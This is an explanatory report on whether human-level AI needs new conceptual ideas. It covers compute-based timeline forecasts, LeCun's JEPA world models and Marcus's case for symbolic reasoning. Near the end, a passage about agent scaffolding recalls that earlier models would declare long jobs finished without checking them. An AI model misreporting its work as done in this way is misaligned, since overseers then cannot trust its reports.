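# Missing conceptual breakthroughs and the timing of transformative AI

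## What does it mean to say that human-level AI is waiting for new ideas?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about whether the methods to build it already exist. Some forecasters expect today's large neural networks to reach human level once companies give them enough computing power and data. Others think that an essential idea is missing, that money and hardware will not supply it, and that nobody can predict when someone will find it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is one of these sceptics. Before he left, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Investors take this possibility seriously.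 Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun's new company and another, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, have each raised over $1 billion to try something else.

People define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is close to the sense used here. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 do not meet that definition, because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and these systems had wide knowledge but were very poor at storing long-term memories. *AI Must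 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general either, so it rejects all such standards and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Transformative AI is a different target from human-level AI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast on the subject, defines that change as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, because growth rose from roughly 0.1% to roughly 1% a year with the industrial revolution. AI could conceivably do that without matching people at everything, so someone can consistently expect current methods to transform the economy but fall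 short of AGI.

### How current methods work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how neural networks work. They pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers when the network makes mistakes. Most leading systems use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, e.g. the words that settle a sentence's meaning.

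Training begins with pre-training, in which the network processes an immense quantity of text, images and other data. From text, it learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't. Human raters supplied the early judgements. Developers now also use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A chain of thought requires extra computation every time someone uses the model, but it has brought large gains on hard problems. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the developer updates them.

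Scaling means giving a known method more compute, data and parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A tenfold increase in training compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this "scaling law" has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The Safety Report stresses that the law is an empirical regularity and may break down at untested scales. It also concerns technical measures of performance, which need not reflect a model's value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, for example, even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

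### How forecasters turn compute into a date

Compute-based forecasts build on that regularity. Forecasters estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI (or transformative AI), project how much the largest training run will use in each future year, and find the year when the projection reaches the estimate. They treat better algorithms as an increase in "effective compute", so a technique that achieves the same performance with a third of the compute counts as a tripling.

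The figures in the Safety Report are enough for a rough illustration. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, though the writers cannot rule out anything between twofold and sixfold. Multiplied together, that is fifteenfold a year. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that AGI needs 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms, a number chosen only for the example. The gap is a factor of 10^4, and 15^t reaches 10^4 when t is about 3.4 years. If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP, a million times more, t is about 8.5 years. So long as growth continues at this pace, a million-fold disagreement about the requirement moves the date by only five years. (The pace itself is uncertain: the Safety Report's writers think that exponential growth in compute is technically feasible until around 2030, and are much less sure about what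 comes after.)

Nobody can measure what human-level AI requires, so forecasters have estimated it from proxies. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the number of operations per second that the human brain performs. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used the compute needed to train a system equivalent to the brain, and its median date was 2050. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model in which AI automates work and the proceeds pay for more AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead extrapolates the length of coding task that AI agents can complete.

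That group credits the brain-based forecasts with "a surprisingly good track record", which seems generous. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg predicted it for the late 2020s, and those dates have not yet arrived.

For anyone who believes that an idea is missing, the weak point of these models is how they represent ideas. Epoch AI concedes that GATE "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension". That dimension can represent an idea that cuts the compute needed for training by two-thirds, but not an idea without which no affordable amount of compute would be enough, because no finite reduction in compute describes it. Defenders of the method have two replies. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that compute may itself drive much of the progress in algorithms, and that AI capabilities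 are less unpredictable than people commonly assume. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* treats its estimate of the compute required as a soft upper bound, meaning that this amount should probably be enough even if a method that needs less is found first. But the estimate is an upper bound only if current methods can reach human-level AI at all, which LeCun and others deny.

### Three claims that usually travel together

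People who say that human-level AI is waiting for a breakthrough tend to make three claims at once. The first (the ceiling) is that current methods will not reach human level at any feasible scale. The second (the missing idea) is that reaching it requires a new idea, which more compute will not supply. The third (the long wait) is that this idea will take a long time to arrive. Only the third is about dates, and it does not follow from the other two.

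The claim that current methods have a ceiling is partly a claim about resources. The Safety Report puts the compute cost of a frontier training run at roughly $500 million, and that of a next-generation run at $1 billion to $10 billion. A sceptic only has to show that a transformer would need more money, chips or data to match a person than anyone will have, even if it could do so in principle.

Someone can believe that LLMs will stall before reaching human-level AI without believing that a new idea is needed. Silver's company is pursuing reinforcement learning from a system's own experience, without human data to imitate. Researchers have worked on this approach since the 1980s, and Silver's AlphaZero used it in 2017 to beat the best specialised programs at several board games. Someone who expects it to succeed where LLMs stall is waiting for engineering and investment more than for a discovery.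 Hassabis is undecided. He has said that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

Of the claims implied by saying that human-level AI is waiting for new ideas, the claim that the wait will be long is the easiest to reject while keeping the rest. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still holds that transformers will not become transformative AI, but expects transformative AI in 2 to 10 years, with more of the probability at the short end, because transformers will speed up the search for their own replacement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, dismisses most alleged limits of current methods but takes two seriously: learning continuously after training, and learning from little data. He would not be surprised if the field had covered only a small fraction of the distance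 to human level on either. He also finds it plausible that human-level performance on both is only a few years away, and says that he just doesn't know. *A Bear Case* is more pessimistic about current methods, expecting none of the known routes to reach AGI, but gives no date: "I don't know the timings". *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, another forum post, puts "is the LLM paradigm enough?" and "how long until someone finds a better one?" on separate branches of a tree of questions.

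For the Safety Report, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, sketched four scenarios for AI to 2030, ranging from a stall to an acceleration, and judged all of them plausible. The stall could result from a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs, among other causes. In the acceleration, significant breakthroughs add to the gains from continued scaling, and AI systems do a growing share of the research. A need for new ideas is therefore compatible with both the slowest and the fastest scenario, depending on whether the ideas are found.

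### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, gave the standard reason to doubt that anyone can predict when an idea will come. They distinguished achievements that need "grind", a lot of work and money applied in a way that people trust to succeed, from those that need "insight", new and unexpected ideas. Grind is fairly predictable. Project managers often estimate the length of a project well if they are not working on it themselves, and even video games, which take a lot of creative work, tend to come out without absurd delays. The paper's extreme example of grind is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in which the efforts of many engineers across many fields average out to a smooth exponential.

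No such average exists for insights. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to prove since the nineteenth century. Its age suggests that a proof is not imminent but reveals little else about the timing, and mathematicians seldom try to predict it more precisely. AI is even harder to predict because nobody knows which insights are missing, whereas mathematicians know what a proof of the hypothesis must show. Armstrong and Sotala allow that the problem would be less severe if any one of several insights were enough, but they would want good grounds for assuming this.

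Experts do poorly even at predicting the order in which such problems will be solved. A 2013 post by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a story in which the mathematician David Hilbert made three predictions to an audience in the early 1920s. He said, roughly, that all of them would probably live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental (MIRI's version has √2 to the power of √2). So far the order has been the reverse. The transcendence result was proved within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

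Tidier answers are not a good reason for a forecaster to prefer grind models. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a model only where its author has shown that grind is all AI requires. They name one approach that makes a convincing case, whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. They criticize "Moore's law, hence AI" arguments, which predict that AI will arrive when computers reach some level of power, often without showing that no new insight is needed. The compute-based forecasts described above are more careful versions of that argument, but the same objection applies to them.

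Of the 62 expert predictions of AI's arrival that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions by non-experts clustered in the same range, and so did predictions that had already failed. This shows that dates for AI have been unreliable, but not that missing insights were the reason, since the experts also lacked any feedback on their guesses.

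The same MIRI post also gives a good counterexample. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked the participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one named the right year, 1997, and most guessed later. People who extended the trend line of chess ratings got it almost exactly right. Chess programmers had many new ideas along the way, but the ideas were small and frequent enough that overall progress stayed steady. Two years after the first paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) returned to the distinction between grind and insight and added in a footnote that it is one of degree.

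### How large an idea?

That footnote matters for forecasting because breakthroughs vary in size. The smallest are tricks of training or use. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no change to the network. The transformer, a new architecture within deep learning, was a bigger step. Replacing deep learning itself would be bigger still. The title of one commentator's post suggests "Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" and offers "a completely novel neurosymbolic approach" (one that combines neural networks with explicit rules) as the alternative. The conceptual size of an idea is also a poor guide to its effect, as the prompting example shows.

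The assumed size of the missing idea affects the forecast in two ways. Small ideas arrive often, so a forecaster who thinks that a training trick is missing can count it as part of the existing trend in algorithmic efficiency and barely change the compute-based date. A replacement for deep learning would be rare, and compute trends don't predict how long it would take to arrive. Size also affects how long an idea takes to reach full-scale use. A modified transformer could use the data centres, training data and software that companies already have, but a system built on other principles might need much of that replaced, which would take longer.

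In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. On his reading, the leading sceptics give different answers. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still be a deep-learning system, though not an LLM, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with methods from outside it. People who agree that LLMs are a dead end can therefore expect quite different waits for AGI.

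## Why does LeCun think AI needs world models, and when does he expect them?

LeCun's alternative to the LLM is a system built around a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Others use the term more loosely. *From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection authority CNIL, explains that LeCun wants a model that can predict possible futures as well as represent the real world. He set out a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) while he was at Meta. In November 2025 he left to build it at his own company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence).

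### What text leaves out

An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, but in 2022 self-driving software was still less reliable than people, even after enormous amounts of training data and millions of simulated trials. LeCun thinks this is because the adolescent already understands how objects move. In their first year, babies learn, mostly by watching, that hidden objects still exist and unsupported ones fall. A learner driver therefore knows, without trying it, that taking a bend too fast will end badly. LeCun calls this knowledge common sense. He thinks much of it does not appear in any text, so a system that learns only from text will have a shallow version of it.

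He also objects that the way LLMs make predictions doesn't extend to video. An LLM gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which works because the vocabulary is limited. The number of possible colour frames of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each one. Video generators instead produce samples of what might come next. LeCun complains that these generators use their capacity on details nobody can predict, such as the ripples on a pond.

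His third objection, that LLMs can hardly reason or plan, has held up poorly. In 2022 he wrote that they had no way to explore several interpretations of a situation or search for the best course of action, and that giving one a goal was "essentially impossible". Developers have since trained LLMs to reason through chains of thought, and people routinely give coding agents goals in plain English. LeCun now concedes part of this, and told Wired that LLMs are becoming "really good at generating code", as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He still thinks they lack lasting memory, since an LLM can take in only a fixed amount of text at once (its context window) and learns nothing permanent from it.

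### The proposed architecture

The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data, and the world model predicts what will happen next. A cost module gives each state a number, which is high for states the system should avoid. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* stresses that every module is differentiable. This means the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and improve the action accordingly.

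For the world model, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose that x is a video clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, and y is a clip of the same car a few seconds later. One neural network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, u, called a representation. A second encoder turns y into another list, v. A third network, the predictor, then tries to produce v from u. Its error is

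D(v, Pred(u, z))

where D measures the distance between the prediction and v, and z stands for whatever the first clip leaves open, in this case whether the car turns left or right. The system uses the value of z that makes the error smallest. Because the predictor never has to reproduce the pixels of y, the representation can keep the car's position and speed and drop the trees beside the road.

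Training can collapse, meaning that both encoders output the same constant whatever the video shows. The error is then always zero, but the representations carry no information. One remedy is to show the network wrong continuations and train it to give them a high error, but LeCun argues that the number of wrong examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers four training criteria: u should carry as much information as possible about its clip, v should carry as much as possible about its own, v should be easy to predict from u, and z should carry as little information as possible. Without the last criterion, the predictor could ignore the past and copy the answer from z.

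VICReg, which LeCun recommends for the first two criteria, works on a batch of examples at a time. It requires each number in the representation to vary across the batch by at least a set amount, so none can be constant. It also pushes the correlations between different numbers towards zero, so that they don't all encode the same fact.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, and the actor repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the total until it settles on a low-cost plan. The system carries out only the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have controlled machines this way for decades, using a method called model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns the model and part of the cost instead of having engineers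 write them. Because planning is slow, he also wants the system to train a fast, reactive policy on its own finished plans, much as a person's driving becomes automatic.

Long tasks need plans at several levels. Someone commuting to work plans to catch a train, which requires driving to the station, which requires standing up and walking to the door. Only the lowest level involves muscles. LeCun therefore proposes stacking JEPAs, with the upper ones predicting further ahead in less detail.

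LeCun called hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem" and the configurator, which has to break a task into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. He also wrote that other researchers had already formulated almost all of its ideas in some form. If he is right, progress in AI depends less on a single new insight than on making known ideas work together. That work still can't be scheduled like ordinary engineering, because nobody knows how to build some of the parts.

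### What V-JEPA 2 showed

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, tested part of the design. The team trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the representations of those parts. To prevent collapse, a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the targets. The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, paired with a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned how a given movement changes the scene. Both networks are transformers, so LeCun objects more to what LLMs predict than to their architecture.

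The researchers then ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the robot data. They gave it a picture of the goal, and it searched for movements whose predicted result came closest to that picture. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, after training Octo further on the same robot recordings. The table gives average success rates over ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

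| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

A second comparison is more relevant to LeCun's case against predicting pixels. Cosmos, a video-generation model, was trained on 20 million hours of video, far more than V-JEPA 2. In one laboratory, planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos for robot control themselves, apparently the first reported attempt, so a more experienced team might get better results from it.

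These tasks are short, and the researchers gave the system a good deal of help. For picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the system didn't have to do the hardest part of the planning. Without these pictures, prediction errors build up with every step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

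### What has appeared in 2026

LeCun's answer to both problems is hierarchy, and his group published a version of it in October 2026. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained stacks of up to four JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. In a simulated maze that a four-legged "ant" has to cross, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation used for planning. The upper levels retained the ant's position but not the pose of its legs, which is the kind of abstraction LeCun had predicted.

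This abstraction appeared only where some features of the scene changed much faster than others. The object-handling datasets showed little of it. The three-level system did poorly in a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. That failure is evidence that data still matters, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) suggested that the maze result, if it holds up, makes long-range planning a problem of architecture rather than data. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a successor to *H-JEPA*, notes that *H-JEPA* must optimise its actions afresh every time it plans, and that a bad subgoal at the top spreads errors down through the levels.

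Scaling also helps this programme. *RoboJEPA* (2026) increased the predictor from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the predictor's error falls predictably with training compute, as it does for LLMs. Larger models succeeded more often on a real robot. However, the system takes no instructions in words and plans its actions to reach a goal shown in a single picture.

JEPAs have been "notoriously fragile" to train, according to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*, which reported on a simpler training recipe called LeWorldModel. *H-JEPA* later used that recipe for its bottom level. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning can fail when a frozen world model meets conditions unlike those it trained on, and presents a version that adapts as it acts. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes VL-JEPA, a vision-language model from December 2025, as roughly equal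 to the best conventional models of similar size on visual tasks, with almost three times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT did not consider matching those models a feat in itself.

So far, the programme has produced better planning in mazes and on tabletops. These results fall far short of the general common sense that motivated the design, and none of the experiments tested whether a JEPA could do the work LLMs do now.

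### Do current models already have world models?

If LLMs learn usable world models from text, LeCun's central argument loses much of its force. The best-known evidence that a model trained to predict sequences can learn a world model comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. When they altered this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using a model of the board and had not simply memorised sequences.

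In a more recent example, Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it was not specifically trained for, including finding a path through a maze, and it solved many of them (*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, 2025).

Other experiments show that such models can be patchy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map its answers implied contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces involved, the law of gravity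 it implied was wrong and differed between samples of solar systems.

A network can evidently predict well without learning the process that generates its data. That supports LeCun's doubts about LLMs, but JEPAs also learn by predicting, and Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness in them when conditions change. The strongest evidence that his approach is better for planning is the comparison with Cosmos on a handful of tasks with one robot arm. The two approaches may also merge. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to an LLM and got leading scores for a model of its size at answering questions about videos.

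### LeCun's dates

LeCun's most easily checked prediction was wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 easily answered questions of this kind the following year. His claim was about what a machine could learn from text, so GPT-4's answers count against it even if, as LeCun could reply, describing the event in words is different from anticipating it from a camera.

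He has been vaguer about human-level AI. In the 2022 paper he described world models as the main obstacle to progress "over the next decades" and expected that working out the problems of his design would "probably take many years". In March 2024, again on Fridman's podcast, he said that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He expected gradual progress, not a sudden discovery that would let somebody switch on an AGI, and said "It's not going to be an event." That October, TechCrunch reported a talk in which he said that getting his whole design to work would take years, "if not a decade". A decade was his minimum in March and sounded more like an upper estimate in October, though I would not read much into loose remarks made on two occasions.

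At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said the current LLM-based approach would last another "three to five years", and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. At an MIT symposium in October 2025, he said world models would be the dominant architecture in three to five years. The first forecast implies a date between January 2028 and January 2030, and the second a date between October 2028 and October 2030.

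In 2026 LeCun has repeated this diagnosis without adding a date. In January he told Le Monde that AMI would begin "the third revolution in AI", after deep learning and chatbots. In March he told Wired that LLMs were "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", and in July he was still calling them a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The News International noted that he had given no timeline for AMI's first world model. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the press to be patient. He said that AMI "starts with fundamental research" and cannot release a product in three months, as an ordinary AI start-up might (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

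Neither forecast about LLMs has reached its date, but the first looks unlikely to come true by January 2028, the early end of its range. A rival would have to displace LLMs from their central place within about 15 months. In March 2026 almost every major AI company still relied on LLMs, according to The News International, and the published JEPA systems are still at the stage of navigating simulated mazes and moving cups. The forecasts may also be hard to score, because developers keep adding to LLMs, and LeCun could reasonably call a future hybrid a world-model system while its makers call it an LLM.

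The first open question LeCun listed in his 2022 paper was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. His own group took a little over four years to publish one trained end to end, and it works mostly in simulation. It still lacks the configurator, the part he found most mysterious.

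## Why does Marcus think AI needs symbolic reasoning, and what dates has he staked on it?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, agrees with LeCun that scaling LLMs will not produce AGI, but he thinks the missing piece is symbol manipulation. He wants AI to store facts exactly and apply a rule to every case it covers, however unfamiliar, as ordinary computer programs do. He thinks neural networks work well on cases that resemble their training data but are unreliable on others. His argument began as a dispute about how the human mind works.

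### Rules and variables

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that some mental abilities are linked. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity. A mind that builds thoughts out of symbols is automatically systematic, because it produces both sentences from the same parts and the same rule for combining them. An engineer can build a systematic neural network, but can just as easily build one that handles the first sentence and not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks do not explain why people are systematic, unless the network is just a way of running a symbolic system.

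Marcus turned this into a concrete test, which he discussed in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Suppose a network has to copy four-digit binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. It trains only on even numbers, such as 0010 → 0010 and 1100 → 1100, and then someone gives it 0011. A person who has seen the same examples will usually answer 0011, but the network will answer 0010. In the simplest kind of network, each example changes the weight between input i and an output unit by

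Δwᵢ = η(t − o)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input digit, t is the correct output, o is the actual output and η is a small constant. Every training number ends in 0, so the last input is always 0 and its weights never change. The correct last output is also always 0, so training pushes the other weights into that unit towards values that produce 0. What the network learns about copying the first three digits sits in different weights and doesn't help with the fourth.

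The rule "copy three digits and write 0" fits the examples equally well, so the network's answer isn't illogical. But people prefer the general rule y = x, where the variable x can stand for anything. Marcus and colleagues found something similar in seven-month-old babies in 1999. After listening for about two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", the babies could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although those syllables were new to them.

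Today's LLMs pass the copying test easily. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that transformers learn attention patterns that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a token and copy it, even in random sequences. That is close to a rule with a variable in it, and nobody programmed it in. But in his book, Marcus also required nested structures and separate records for individual people and things. In a note to *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, he says that he "first anticipated hallucinations" in 2001. Hallucinations, the invented facts that LLMs sometimes state, are still a problem.

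Marcus wants to add symbolic reasoning to neural networks and has never proposed abandoning them. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its poor transfer to new situations, and called it "one tool among many". *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposed a hybrid architecture that combines neural networks with symbols, a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), machinery for reasoning over that knowledge, and "cognitive models", which are lasting internal records of who and what is in a situation and how it is changing. Cognitive models are close to LeCun's world model, except that Marcus expects symbols to play a part in them.

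### What the experiments found

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) built SCAN, a test that pairs about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice", with the action sequences they stand for. When they trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Then they taught the networks "jump" only on its own, but taught them other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice". When they tested the networks on "jump twice" and other combinations with "jump", accuracy fell to about 1%, though a child who knows "twice" would find the task trivial.

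Later networks closed most of that gap without symbolic parts. In *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022), Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 examples of how to break a command into simpler ones. It then got at least 99% of SCAN right, including commands longer than those in the examples, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Lake and Baroni themselves reported in 2023 that a standard transformer, trained on a stream of small tasks whose word meanings kept changing, matched people at interpreting made-up instructions, with both scoring roughly 80%. It still failed on sequences longer than those in its training. The 2018 networks evidently failed because they lacked suitable training, not because the task was beyond networks in general.

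The best-known recent test is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs, began to fail at around eight and failed completely soon after ten. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much, which was the hardest result to reconcile with the view that they can follow rules. Marcus called the paper a possible "knockout blow" for LLMs.

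Alex Lawsen replied that the test was partly unfair. A fifteen-disc solution has 32,767 moves, which at five tokens a move is about 164,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. The Apple team had also marked models as failing on versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, that have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Hanoi moves, the models wrote a correct one. His reply doesn't explain why models had trouble at eight to ten discs, where the list of moves easily fits in one answer. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), confirmed that models still had trouble at around eight discs, but found that they could solve solvable versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

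A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if it has learned the rule. If it applies the rule correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, or about 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues got a small LLM through all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disc puzzle without an error by asking for one move at a time and having several copies vote on it. Marcus accepts that many people would also slip up with eight discs, but replies that people built computers to avoid depending on human accuracy. His complaint is then about reliability, which ordinary engineering may be able to provide.

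### How a neurosymbolic system works

The clearest examples come from Google DeepMind. AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine takes the premises of a geometry problem and deduces everything that follows from them by fixed rules, which guarantee that each deduction is valid. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model proposes an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that the base angles of a triangle with two equal sides are equal, the model might add the midpoint of the base. The engine can then show that the two halves are congruent. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written hints about what to add, and 25 with the language model.

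AlphaProof, from the same year, used a network to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic axioms, and the network trained on the proofs that passed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" AI model with the hyper-literal checker. Together with a newer AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal.

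A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of six problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. They wrote in ordinary prose, and no Lean checker verified their final answers. This is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that rigorous reasoning needs a symbolic component, although the companies may have used such checkers during training.

A smaller result from 2026 favours combining neural and symbolic methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a solver with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that require reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The solver searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public set for a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53%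 in a contest that limited hardware. Case and Danger say the combination beat either part alone, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

### Did tools and code prove him right?

In 2022, before anyone knew the result, Marcus and Scott Alexander argued about what would count as vindication. Alexander had noticed that GPT-3 answered many of the questions Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's errors, and he expected larger models to keep fixing such errors. Marcus's reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave the following probabilities for the two men.

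| Claim | Marcus | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a paradigm shift | 90% | 60% |
| AGI needs symbol manipulation as part of the mix | 80% | 34% |

Marcus accepted the two of Alexander's five proposed bets that concerned a paradigm shift. He found others too vague, because both sides could claim victory if AGI turned out to be half LLM and half symbolic database. He said he would count it as a paradigm shift if an LLM were only one component of a larger architecture that had, for instance, a memory for writing and reading symbolic statements. He promised to admit on YouTube that he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could follow whole novels and films.

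Something like that hybrid system now exists. Marcus says that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional software, and "everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it" (translated from Spanish). Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) connects the claim with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code leaked in March 2026. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, and one academic estimate put 98.4% of them in the infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action, the software carries it out and the model continues. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model working alone for ten steps would get lost, forget the middle of a long job or declare it finished without checking. Rules outside the model corrected this.

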